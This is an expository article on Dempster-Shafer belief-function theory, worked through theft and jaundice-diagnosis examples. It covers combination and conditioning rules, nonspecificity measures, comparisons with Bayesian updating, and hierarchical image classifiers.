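# Nonspecific evidence in the theory of belief functions

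## Mass, belief and two kinds of nonspecific evidence

The theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from uncertain and incomplete evidence. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and people have since applied it in medicine, target tracking, auditing and risk analysis. A belief function comes from spreading a total weight of 1 over sets of hypotheses, rather than over single hypotheses as a probability function does. Evidence that one of two hypotheses is true can therefore support the pair without supporting either one alone. Such evidence is nonspecific. Some writers also use the word for a report that leaves open which of several events it concerns, and the two uses are closely related.

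Something has been stolen from a house, and the thief is one of three people: the brothers Adam and Ben, or their lodger Carl. A witness saw the thief leave and says it was one of the brothers, but could not tell which. There is an 80 per cent chance that the witness had a proper view. Otherwise the testimony is not evidence for or against anyone. So "Adam or Ben" has support of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 does not favour any of the three suspects.

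Giving each brother half of the 0.8 misrepresents the testimony. Suppose Ben turns out to have been abroad. His 0.4 is removed, leaving 0.4 for Adam and the uncommitted 0.2. Rescaling these to a total of 1 gives Adam 0.67. The split has discarded half of the testimony, although the witness never singled out Ben. If the whole 0.8 is assigned to the pair instead, clearing Ben transfers all of it to Adam, who then has 0.8. The equal split also fails to distinguish this witness from a detective who holds separate clues worth 0.4 against each brother.

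A Bayesian could reply that the 0.2 need not stay uncommitted. Dividing it equally among all three gives Adam and Ben 0.47 each and Carl 0.07, and clearing Ben then raises Adam to 0.875. The calculation is coherent, but it needs a figure for how likely each person was before the witness spoke, and "equally likely" depends on how one lists the possibilities. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, makes this the main objection to equal splits, since dividing one of two possibilities into two finer ones reduces the other's share from a half to a third. If the police list "Ben alone" and "Ben with a friend" separately, Adam's share of the witness's 0.8 drops from 0.4 to 0.27, even though nobody has learned anything about him.

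### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

The frame, written Θ, is a set of mutually exclusive hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Here Θ = {Adam, Ben, Carl}. A mass function m assigns non-negative weights to the subsets of Θ. The weights sum to 1, and the empty set gets weight 0. The mass m(A) is the support given to A but not to any proper subset of A. A focal set is any subset with positive mass.

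The witness gives a mass function with two focal sets:

m({Adam, Ben}) = 0.8, m(Θ) = 0.2

This is a simple support function, a mass function that assigns mass s to one set and 1−s to the whole frame. The 0.2 on Θ is uncommitted, so it does not count as support for Carl. If the witness had seen nothing, m(Θ) would be 1, giving the vacuous mass function, which represents complete ignorance.

For any hypothesis set A, belief is the total mass on subsets of A, which is the support that entails A. Plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap A, which is the support that does not rule A out.

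Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B with B∩A ≠ ∅

For the witness they come out as follows.

| Set | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Adam} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {Ben} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {Carl} | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {Adam, Ben} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| {Adam, Carl} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {Ben, Carl} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Θ | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The plausibility of a set is always 1 minus the belief in its complement, so Carl has plausibility 0.2 because the belief in the brothers is 0.8. Belief in Adam and belief in "not Adam" are both 0, which is impossible with a probability function because the two values must add up to 1. Under the vacuous mass function, every proper subset of Θ has belief 0, and every set except the empty set has plausibility 1.

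Bel and Pl are also bounds on probability functions. Dividing each mass among the members of its set, in any proportions, gives a probability function that lies everywhere between Bel and Pl and is therefore compatible with Bel. For this reason, Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, treat a belief function as a summary of a family of probability functions. Denœux disagrees, because although the family exists mathematically, its members have no particular meaning in the theory. This disagreement matters little until the belief function is updated with a new fact.

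The pignistic probability, a member of the family that the Belgian researcher Philippe Smets introduced for betting, divides each mass equally among the elements of its set. For the witness it gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, the same figures as the equal split. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (Smarandache, Martin and Osswald, 2011) describes it as the most used way of getting from masses to probabilities. Unlike the Bayesian calculation, Smets's method keeps the mass on the pair while evidence is still arriving and divides it only when a decision is due.

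### Where the numbers come from

The 0.8 is a probability about what the evidence means, not about who did it. Denœux gives a similar example, in which a short-sighted witness saw only that a murderer was a man and is drunk 20 per cent of the time. If the witness was sober, the testimony means that the murderer is one of the two male suspects; if not, it means nothing. We don't have to assume that the murderer was chosen by chance.

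The mathematics for this comes from Dempster's 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster began with a probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each of its points to a set of points in another space. For the theft, the first space has two points, "proper view" and "no proper view", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The mapping sends "proper view" to {Adam, Ben} and "no proper view" to Θ. Dempster called the values listed in the table as Bel and Pl lower and upper probabilities. The paper also gives a rule for combining sources of information, with a rule for conditioning as a special case.

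Dempster was working on statistical inference, but Shafer wanted to use the same calculus for evidence with no statistical model. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls the idea as distributing belief, some of it to individual hypotheses and some only to groups of them. Shafer's dissertation accordingly renamed lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and gave axioms for them. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) then set out the frame of discernment, simple support functions and discounting in a form that engineers could use. One of Shafer's favourite applications was working out which of two rooms in a Kansas farmhouse was the original building, using evidence from the ceiling, the crawl space and talk with neighbours.

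### Combining two pieces of evidence

Suppose the police find a boot print by the back door. Its size fits Ben and Carl but not Adam, and there is a 0.5 chance that it dates from the night of the theft. This evidence gives a second simple support function, with mass 0.5 on {Ben, Carl} and 0.5 on Θ.

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions. It pairs each focal set of the first with each focal set of the second and assigns the product of their masses to their intersection.

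| | Print: {Ben, Carl}, 0.5 | Print: Θ, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness: {Adam, Ben}, 0.8 | {Ben}, 0.40 | {Adam, Ben}, 0.40 |
| Witness: Θ, 0.2 | {Ben, Carl}, 0.10 | Θ, 0.10 |

Ben now has belief 0.40 and plausibility 1, although neither piece of evidence points to Ben alone. The 0.40 is the chance that the view was good and the print is genuine, in which case Ben is the only person who fits both. Adam's plausibility has fallen to 0.5 and Carl's stays at 0.2.

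If the print fits Carl alone, the upper left cell changes. "One of the brothers" and "Carl" cannot both be true, so a product of 0.40 lands on the empty set. The total product mass on empty intersections is the conflict, k. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1−k. With k = 0.40 the remaining 0.40 on the brothers, 0.10 on Carl and 0.10 on Θ become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In general, for any non-empty set A:

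m(A) = [sum of m₁(B)·m₂(C) over all B, C with B∩C = A] / (1−k)

k = sum of m₁(B)·m₂(C) over all B, C with B∩C = ∅

The order of combination makes no difference, and combining with the vacuous mass function changes nothing. Anyone who only wants to rank single hypotheses can use a shortcut, which is to multiply the plausibilities that each source gives to a hypothesis and divide by 1−k. In the first version of the print, Adam's plausibility is 1 × 0.5 and Carl's is 0.2 × 1, as in the table. The shortcut is useful on large frames because a frame of 20 hypotheses has more than a million non-empty subsets, though in practice most mass functions have only a few focal sets.

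Multiplying the masses assumes that the two sources are independent, which here means that the quality of the witness's view has no bearing on the age of the print. Shafer's book required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" but left users to judge when that condition holds. Readers found this inadequate, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld complained that Bayesian theory at least has methods for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer's answer is that Bayesians make a similar judgement when they decide to condition on something, before they apply any such methods. That seems fair, but it still gives users of Dempster's rule no test for independence.

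Suppose a second witness, also reliable with probability 0.8, also reports "one of the brothers". If the two witnesses are independent, their testimony fails only when both are unreliable, so the combined degree of belief in the report is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Shafer traces this calculation to Bishop George Hooper in 1699. But if the second witness merely repeats the first, the extra 0.16 comes from counting the same evidence twice.

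Hooper also had a rule for hearsay. If only the second witness comes forward and reports what the first one said, the support is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In Shafer's theory this is a case of discounting, which multiplies every mass by a credibility α and moves the remainder to the whole frame.

m′(A) = α·m(A) for every A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = α·m(Θ) + (1−α)

Discounting reduces the weight of a report without changing its content. With α = 0.8, the first witness's mass on the brothers falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the mass on Θ rises from 0.2 to 0.36.

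### Two doctors and a conflict of 0.9999

The rescaling step has attracted more criticism than any other part of the rule. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, recast the theory in terms of relational databases to clear up some of the controversy. Much of that controversy goes back to an example Zadeh devised in 1979, in which two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to a brain tumour and 0.01 to meningitis, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis.

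The only non-empty intersection is meningitis with meningitis, which has a product mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rest of the product mass falls on empty intersections, so the conflict is k = 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1−k gives meningitis a mass of exactly 1, so the combination makes it certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The zeros matter as much as the rescaling. The first doctor gives concussion a plausibility of 0, meaning it is impossible, and the second does the same for the tumour. If both are right about what is impossible, only meningitis remains, and multiplying two ordinary probability functions point by point gives the same answer. Real doctors can rarely rule out a colleague's diagnosis absolutely, so suppose we discount each doctor's opinion slightly, leaving a little mass on the whole frame.

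| Mass each doctor leaves on Θ | Conflict k | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.057 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

With 0.01 on the frame, tumour and concussion are equally supported and meningitis is a remote third, as most people expect. The table supports Zadeh's critics and his targets about equally. The absurd result disappears after a tiny, reasonable admission of doubt. But the method is fragile at that point, because its output falls from 1 to 0.34 when one part in ten thousand moves, and a user who looks only at the final masses gets no warning.

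The value of k serves as a warning because it shows how strongly the sources conflict. Denœux points out that when two sources contradict each other outright, the assumption that both are trustworthy has failed, and it is more cautious to assume only that at least one of them is. The sources are then combined by taking unions instead of intersections. For the undiscounted doctors, this puts 0.98 on {tumour, concussion} and needs no rescaling, but it doesn't decide between the two.

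k can be large even without disagreement. Smarandache and colleagues note that combining a mass function with a copy of itself usually gives a positive k. For example, if two people each put 0.5 on Adam and 0.5 on Ben, k is 0.5 even though they agree completely.

### Two ways to learn that something is true

Conditioning is the update made when someone learns for certain that the truth lies in a set B. Probability functions have one standard formula for this, P(A∩B)/P(B), while belief functions have two candidate formulas.

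Dempster conditioning moves each mass m(A) to A∩B and rescales. It is Dempster's rule with a second mass function that has all its mass on B, and it is what happened when Ben's trip abroad moved 0.8 from the brothers to Adam. Envelope conditioning, or the generalized Bayes rule, applies Bayes' rule to every probability function compatible with Bel and keeps the lowest and highest results. Fagin and Halpern proved a closed formula for those two extremes, and found that essentially the same formula was already in Dempster's 1967 paper, buried in heavy notation. Writing ¬B for the complement of B, the new belief and plausibility of A are:

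| | New Bel(A) | New Pl(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster conditioning | [Bel(A∪¬B) − Bel(¬B)] / [1 − Bel(¬B)] | Pl(A∩B) / Pl(B) |
| Envelope conditioning | Bel(A∩B) / [Bel(A∩B) + Pl(¬A∩B)] | Pl(A∩B) / [Pl(A∩B) + Bel(¬A∩B)] |

Dempster conditioning requires Pl(B) > 0. Fagin and Halpern's version requires the stronger condition Bel(B) > 0, so with the witness's testimony alone it is undefined for B = {Adam, Carl}, which has belief 0. It becomes defined after the print that fits only Carl is added. The masses are then 2/3 on {Adam, Ben}, 1/6 on {Carl} and 1/6 on Θ, so {Adam, Carl} has belief 1/6.

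An alibi now rules out Ben, so B = {Adam, Carl}. Under Dempster conditioning, the 2/3 on {Adam, Ben} moves to Adam, the 1/6 on Carl stays where it is, and the 1/6 on Θ moves to {Adam, Carl}. Adam then has belief 2/3 and plausibility 5/6. Under envelope conditioning, his plausibility is also 5/6, but his belief is 0. This is because one of the compatible probability functions assigns the entire 2/3 to Ben and the 1/6 from Θ to Carl, so Adam has probability 0.

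The two methods give different results because they hold different things fixed. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, explains that Dempster conditioning assumes new information doesn't affect the probabilities behind the evidence, so an alibi for Ben doesn't change the chance that the witness had a proper view. Envelope conditioning allows that the witness's mass of 2/3 may all have belonged to Ben, in which case the alibi eliminates it. When every focal set has a single member, there is no mass to divide among members, and both methods give the ordinary conditional probability. The three prisoners puzzle is the usual example in the dispute over which method to use.

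### Two senses of "nonspecific"

In its first sense the word describes mass on sets with more than one member. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's measure of it starts from Hartley's measure of a plain set, log₂|A|, where |A| is the number of members. That is the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one member, so a pair counts 1 and a set of four counts 2. Their measure is the average of this quantity, weighted by mass:

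N(m) = sum of m(A)·log₂|A| over all focal sets A

Ronald Yager's specificity measure instead increases as evidence becomes more specific. It divides each mass by the size of its set and adds the results, giving the sum of m(A)/|A|. The two measures compare as follows for the theft:

| Evidence | Nonspecificity (Dubois and Prade) | Specificity (Yager) |
|---|---|---|
| None (vacuous) | 1.58 | 0.33 |
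| Witness alone | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| Witness, and print fitting Ben or Carl | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Any probability function on Θ | 0 | 1 |

Both scales have the vacuous mass function at one end and the probability functions at the other. Smarandache and colleagues object that a function giving three hypotheses a third each scores the same as one that gives all its mass to the first, when they would expect the second function to be more specific. The objection is reasonable if the measure is meant to cover uncertainty in general, but nonspecificity in this sense covers only imprecision. An even spread over single hypotheses is a different kind of uncertainty, which the literature calls discord or conflict within one mass function.

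Smarandache and colleagues also divide N by its maximum, log₂|Θ|, to get a degree between 0 and 1 that can be compared across frames. One drawback is that adding a hypothesis that no evidence supports can lower the degree. In one of their examples, adding a fourth hypothesis of this kind to the frame lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20.

There are good reasons to keep the original formula. Arthur Ramer proved that it is the only one that satisfies a list of natural requirements, including additivity and continuity. It also remains in use. *Combination of interval-valued belief structures based on belief entropy* (2020) lists it with nine other measures of uncertainty for mass functions, one of which, by Jiroušek and Shenoy, contains it as a term. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) presents it as the extension of Hartley's measure to belief functions.

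The second sense comes from the Swedish defence researcher Johan Schubert, who in *On Nonspecific Evidence* (1993) calls evidence nonspecific when it is uncertain which event it refers to. For example, an anonymous witness might describe "the burglar at Baker Street" when two shops on that street have been burgled. Schubert divides a report into an event part, about which event it concerns, and an action part, about what happened. The witness's action part is a single tentative claim, that the burglar might have had red hair, but the event part could refer to either burglary.

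On the face of it this has little to do with mass on sets. But suppose the house had two thefts, one on Monday and one on Friday, and somebody overheard Ben confess to "the theft". Say this report deserves 0.7. On the frame {Adam, Ben, Carl} it is as specific as a report can be, with 0.7 on Ben alone. What is missing is the day. So let each hypothesis name both a culprit and the theft that the report concerns. The frame now has six members, from (Adam, Monday) to (Carl, Friday), and the report puts 0.7 on a set of two:

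m({(Ben, Monday), (Ben, Friday)}) = 0.7, m(Θ) = 0.3

This is ordinary nonspecific evidence in the first sense. The standard name for the step is vacuous extension, which Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, defines as moving the mass on a set B to the set of all pairs that join a member of B to any answer to the second question. The same step suits the wording of reports, since Schubert (1996), in *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, treats the event part, which may be a disjunction such as "the first burglary or the second", as one component of the proposition.

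The measure N shows how much nonspecificity the missing day adds. If the eavesdropper had been sure that the talk was about Monday, the 0.7 would sit on the single pair (Ben, Monday) and the 0.3 on the three Monday pairs, for a nonspecificity of 0.48. Without the day it is 1.48. The difference is exactly 1, which corresponds to the one yes-or-no answer needed to tell Monday from Friday. If there were four possible thefts and no evidence about which one was meant, the difference would be 2.

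Combining this report with others requires a frame that describes both thefts at once, because another report may concern a different day. Three possible culprits on each day make nine hypotheses, and "Ben confessed to one of them" covers the five in which Ben is guilty at least once. If a neighbour now reports, with weight 0.6, that Adam was Monday's thief, the two reports intersect in one hypothesis, Adam on Monday and Ben on Friday. This hypothesis receives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and there is no conflict. Someone who assumed that both reports were about the same theft would assign this 0.42 to the empty set.

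This approach makes the frame large: three suspects and ten thefts already give 59,049 hypotheses. Schubert instead leaves the event out of the frame and first sorts the reports into groups, one for each event, taking conflict within a group as a sign that some of its reports belong in other groups.

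## A test that points to a group of diseases

Diagnosis usually involves only the first kind of nonspecificity, because the doctor knows which patient a test result belongs to. A test can show that something is wrong with the liver without showing which liver disease it is. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, by Gordon and Shortliffe, uses the example of a patient with cholestatic jaundice, in which the skin turns yellow because bile is not draining properly. It reduces the possible causes to four. Hepatitis and cirrhosis are diseases of the liver itself, while gallstones and pancreatic cancer block the flow of bile from outside it. The frame is Θ = {hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}, and much of the evidence bears only on whether the cause is inside or outside the liver.

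Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe came to the theory through MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s that identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. Its rules attached a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1, to one organism at a time. A smear showing gram-negative bacteria supports a class of organisms, but MYCIN's developers had to encode it as a list of organisms, each with its own factor. Gordon and Shortliffe admit that these factors were based more on guesswork than on data. The breakdown was also often unnecessary. A doctor who is fairly sure that an infection comes from the enteric family can prescribe an aminoglycoside and a cephalosporin without knowing which member is responsible.

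They objected to two steps in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian with no other information might divide the support for a class equally among its members. And if a test supports "inside the liver" to degree 0.6, they expected a Bayesian to give the other 0.4 to "outside the liver", although the test provides no evidence for gallstones or cancer. A simple support function avoids both steps by leaving 0.6 on the pair and 0.4 on Θ. Judea Pearl soon showed that a Bayesian can avoid them too.

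### Combining the observations

Suppose one observation supports the liver pair to degree 0.6 and a second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Evidence against hepatitis is evidence for the other three diseases taken together, so the two mass functions are:

m₁({hepatitis, cirrhosis}) = 0.6, m₁(Θ) = 0.4

m₂({cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}) = 0.7, m₂(Θ) = 0.3

Dempster's rule combines them as follows.

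| | Not hepatitis, 0.7 | Θ, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liver pair, 0.6 | {cirrhosis}, 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.18 |
| Θ, 0.4 | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer}, 0.28 | Θ, 0.12 |

No intersection is empty, so the masses need no rescaling. Cirrhosis has belief 0.42, because {cirrhosis} is the only focal set that entails it, and plausibility 1, because all four focal sets contain it. Hepatitis belongs only to the pair and the frame, so its plausibility is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. Gallstones and cancer each have plausibility 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

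Gordon and Shortliffe then add a third observation, which supports hepatitis itself to degree 0.8. This contradicts the 0.42 on cirrhosis and the 0.28 on "not hepatitis", so the conflict is k = 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The rule therefore divides the surviving products by 0.44. The new masses are 0.545 on hepatitis, 0.191 on cirrhosis, 0.082 on the pair, 0.127 on "not hepatitis" and 0.055 on Θ.

| Hypothesis | Bel, two observations | Pl, two observations | Bel, three observations | Pl, three observations |
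|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 | 0.30 | 0.545 | 0.682 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 | 1 | 0.191 | 0.455 |
| Gallstones | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Cancer | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Inside the liver | 0.60 | 1 | 0.818 | 1 |
| Outside the liver | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.182 |

The third observation reverses the ranking of hepatitis and cirrhosis, but it strengthens the case for liver disease, since hepatitis is one. A doctor who only needs to know whether the problem is in the liver has a fairly firm answer, even though the specific disease is still uncertain.

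MYCIN's formula handled contradictory evidence differently from Dempster's rule. Suppose one rule supports the bacterium *Pseudomonas* to degree 0.4 and another counts against it to degree 0.8. MYCIN combined these into a single certainty factor of −0.667, which doesn't show that any evidence supported *Pseudomonas*. Dempster's rule gives 0.118 for *Pseudomonas*, 0.706 against it and 0.176 uncommitted. When the evidence on each side has equal strength s, MYCIN's answer was 0, the same as for no evidence, whereas Dempster's rule assigns s/(1+s) to each side. Gordon and Shortliffe considered this an advantage of Dempster's rule, arguing that having strong evidence on both sides is different from having none.

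### The cost of many subsets

A frame of four diseases has a manageable 16 subsets. INTERNIST, a diagnostic program of the same period, covered about 600 diseases. Its patients could also have more than one disease at once, such as gallstones and cirrhosis, which breaks the requirement that exactly one hypothesis in the frame is true. Treating every combination of diseases as a separate hypothesis restores the requirement, but the frame then has 2⁶⁰⁰ members and 2^(2⁶⁰⁰) subsets. Gordon and Shortliffe call the computational implications "harrowing". They preferred INTERNIST's practice of sorting the candidate diseases into mutually exclusive groups, each of which can serve as a frame.

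Even a frame of ordinary size can require a lot of computation. *Complexity of Hierarchical Trees in Evidence Theory* estimates that brute force, which pairs every subset with every other, takes on the order of 2²ⁿ steps for n hypotheses, or about a trillion for 20. Its proposed data structure lowers the worst case to 2²ⁿ⁻², the same reduction as removing one hypothesis from the frame. Tracking only the sets with positive mass helps at first, but each new simple support function can double their number. Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that the general problem is #P-complete, a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general method.

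Combining evidence takes much less computing time when every item is for or against a single hypothesis. Barnett had found in 1981 that the time then grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses. The method first pools the evidence for each hypothesis and the evidence against it, then combines the two totals, and finally works out how the hypotheses affect one another. Gordon and Shortliffe tried it on eight MYCIN rules about three organisms. *Streptococcus* had belief 0.70 and plausibility 0.82, compared with 0.16 and 0.23 for *Staphylococcus* and 0.02 and 0.08 for *Pseudomonas*. The method would have been enough for MYCIN as it stood, but it does not cover evidence for a class such as "inside the liver", and the need to handle such evidence was the reason for adopting the theory.

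Doctors have no use for most of the subsets, such as {hepatitis, gallstones}, because they are not clinical categories. The useful sets form a tree, with the frame at the top, "inside the liver" and "outside the liver" below it, and the four diseases at the bottom. In 1985 Gordon and Shortliffe published a method that keeps mass only on sets in such a tree. Evidence for these sets is easy to combine because any two of them are either nested or disjoint, so their intersection is either in the tree or empty. Evidence against a set can put mass on a set outside the tree, such as "not hepatitis". The method moves that mass to the smallest set in the tree that contains the original set.

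With the first two jaundice observations, the approximation moves 0.28 from "not hepatitis" to Θ. The beliefs in cirrhosis and in the liver pair correctly stay at 0.42 and 0.60, but the plausibility of hepatitis rises from 0.30 to 0.58. The approximation loses 40 per cent of the evidence against hepatitis, even in a case small enough to calculate exactly by hand.

In *Implementing Dempster's rule for hierarchical evidence* (1987), Shafer and Roger Logan gave an exact algorithm for trees that made the approximation unnecessary. It works because most of the detail in one branch makes no difference to the others. To combine the evidence about hepatitis with the evidence about the liver as a whole, we need only three numbers: the support for hepatitis, the support against it and the remainder. The algorithm passes such summaries up the tree, combines them at each class, and then works back down.

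All three jaundice observations can be combined in this way. The 0.8 for hepatitis and the 0.7 against it give 0.545 for, 0.318 against and 0.136 uncommitted. The calculation then moves up the tree to the liver, where the 0.545 counts as support because hepatitis is a liver disease. The 0.318 has no effect there, because "not hepatitis" is compatible with causes inside and outside the liver. Combining 0.545 with the direct evidence of 0.6 gives 1 − 0.455 × 0.4 = 0.818. The calculation then moves back down to cirrhosis, which requires that the cause is in the liver and is not hepatitis, so its belief is 0.6 × 0.318 = 0.191. Both figures match the table, and the method doesn't require listing the subsets. If each class has a limited number of branches, the amount of computation grows roughly with the size of the tree.

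Evidence does not always fit a hierarchy. For the jaundice patient, a risk factor shared by gallstones and cirrhosis would not fit, because cirrhosis belongs to the group of causes inside the liver and gallstones to the group outside it. Pinto Prieto and de Haan (2022), in *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination*, show that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a collection of evidence fits a hierarchy, and so whether Shafer and Logan's algorithm applies. They also consider two ways of dealing with evidence that doesn't fit.

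### Pearl's Bayesian answer

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replied to Gordon and Shortliffe in *On evidential reasoning in a hierarchy of hypotheses* (1986). Pearl's proposal was to describe a test by its likelihood ratio for the class it bears on:

λ = P(result | disease in A) / P(result | disease outside A)

Suppose the result is equally probable under hepatitis and cirrhosis, and equally probable under gallstones and cancer. The update then multiplies the prior probability of each disease in A by λ, leaves the others alone and rescales:

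P′(h) = λP(h) / [λP(A) + 1 − P(A)] for h in A

P′(h) = P(h) / [λP(A) + 1 − P(A)] for h outside A

Suppose that, before the test, hepatitis and gallstones have probability 0.4 each and cirrhosis and cancer 0.1 each. A test with λ = 2.5 for the liver raises the combined probability of hepatitis and cirrhosis from 0.5 to 0.714, with 0.571 for hepatitis and 0.143 for cirrhosis. Hepatitis is still four times as probable as cirrhosis, as it was before the test. The two diseases share the increase in proportion to their priors, but the test itself does not favour either of them.

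This answers the first complaint, because Bayesian reasoning does not require the equal split. The second complaint also fails, because the test result lowers the combined probability of gallstones and cancer from 0.5 to 0.286. The 0.286 is what remains of their prior probability and does not represent support from the test.

Pearl's method needs a prior for every disease and returns a single probability for each, even when the inputs are rough. Critics at the time objected that these figures were more precise than anyone's knowledge and hid the range in which the true probability might lie. The objection is weaker when good data exist, as when a hospital can use its records to estimate how often jaundice comes from gallstones. In other cases the prior may be little more than a guess, and a range calculated without it is then more informative about the state of the evidence.

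### Why the two methods agree

When a full prior is available, Dempster's rule gives the same result as Pearl's. The prior serves as a mass function that puts P(h) on each single disease h, and Dempster's rule combines it with a simple support function that puts s on A and 1−s on Θ, where s is less than 1.

A disease h in A is compatible with both focal sets, so it keeps its full prior:

P(h)·s + P(h)·(1−s) = P(h)

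A disease outside A is compatible only with Θ. It keeps P(h)·(1−s), and the other part, P(h)·s, falls on the empty set. The total conflict is therefore k = s·[1−P(A)], and the rule divides what is left by:

1 − k = P(A) + (1−s)·[1−P(A)]

After rescaling, each disease in A has P(h)/(1−k) and each disease outside it has (1−s)·P(h)/(1−k). Dividing the top and bottom of both fractions by 1−s turns them into Pearl's two formulas, with

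λ = 1/(1−s)

Support of 0.6 for the liver pair corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. With equal priors of 0.25 for each disease, the pair's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. Gordon and Shortliffe expected a Bayesian to report 0.6, which would correspond to a ratio of only 1.5. The same formula covers evidence against a hypothesis. Support of 0.7 against hepatitis corresponds to a ratio of 3.33 in favour of the other three diseases, or equivalently a ratio of 0.3 for hepatitis relative to them.

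The argument extends to any mass function. Combining one with a full prior multiplies each single disease's prior by its plausibility, so these plausibilities act as likelihoods. After the first two jaundice observations, they are 0.30 for hepatitis, 1 for cirrhosis, and 0.40 each for gallstones and cancer. With equal priors, the resulting probabilities are 0.143 for hepatitis, 0.476 for cirrhosis, and 0.190 each for gallstones and cancer. A doctor can collect all the evidence first and bring in the prior at the end, or start from the prior and update as results arrive, and get the same answer either way.

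Multiplying the plausibilities from two tests corresponds to the Bayesian assumption that the test results are independent given each disease. If both tests respond to the same inflammation, for example, a patient with hepatitis will tend to score high on both or low on both, and multiplying will overstate the evidence in both the Bayesian and the belief-function analysis.

The liver pair now has probability 0.325/0.525 = 0.619, down from 0.714 after the first observation alone, whereas its belief stayed at 0.60. The probability fell because the prior had placed some probability on hepatitis specifically, and the evidence against hepatitis removed part of it. The belief function had no separate support for hepatitis to remove. Pearl (1990) interprets belief functions as "probabilities of provability". On this reading, 0.60 is the probability that the evidence proves the cause is in the liver,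 and 0.619 is the probability that the cause is in the liver.

A full prior also removes the advantage that Gordon and Shortliffe saw in their treatment of contradictory evidence. If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* to degree 0.8 and another counts against it to the same degree, the likelihood ratios are 5 and 0.2. Their product is 1, so the prior does not change, just as it would not change if there were no evidence. The masses still show that the evidence conflicted, but the final probabilities do not.

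Belief functions therefore do not conflict with Bayes in the jaundice case once the doctor supplies a full prior. Which method to use depends on whether a prior is available and whether a record of support for classes of diseases is worth keeping. Updating without a prior is harder, and this report returns to it in the example of a fight between a boxer and a wrestler.

Pathfinder is a large expert system for diagnosing lymph node disease. Its developers turned to nonprobabilistic methods when their early probabilistic ones proved too limited, but their experimental and theoretical work persuaded them to return to probability. Pathologists who could estimate the necessary probabilities had little to gain from leaving them out. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented in 1988, compared three methods on the system. The first was Bayes' theorem,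 with findings assumed independent given each disease. The second, odds-likelihood updating, also assumed independence given the absence of each disease, which is a much stronger requirement when there are many diseases. The third was related to Dempster-Shafer theory.

### Image classifiers with masses on classes

The masses in the jaundice example come from a doctor's judgement, but recent classifiers learn masses from data. A standard image classifier ends in a softmax layer, which converts the network's scores into probabilities for single classes. If a photograph could show either a rose or a tulip, softmax must divide the probability between them. A random-set neural network, which Manchingal and colleagues described in 2025, can put mass on the pair.

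Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, adapt this network to labels that form a tree, such as rose and tulip under flower. Like Gordon and Shortliffe, they face too many subsets to use them all, since the hundred classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection have about 10³⁰. To choose the focal sets, they use a trained image model, the Swin Transformer, to convert each training picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm to group pictures whose numbers are close together. All the labels that occur in one cluster form a focal set. They also keep every single class, and discard very large sets because mass on those would be close to complete ignorance. Replacing each fine label with its parent gives the focal sets for the coarse labels.

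The sets therefore group classes that look alike, whereas the jaundice tree grouped diseases by where they occur. In zoology or botany the two groupings will often coincide, but they need not, since a cluster could contain a green insect and the leaf it sits on.

The network outputs a belief for each focal set, and a formula converts the beliefs into masses. As printed, the formula is exact only when the chosen family contains every non-empty subset of each focal set. If the family includes a cluster of three species but not the pairs within it, the formula adds the beliefs of the single species when it should subtract them. Penalties during training discourage negative masses and totals above 1, and any remaining mass goes to the whole frame. The method predicts the class with the highest pignistic probability.

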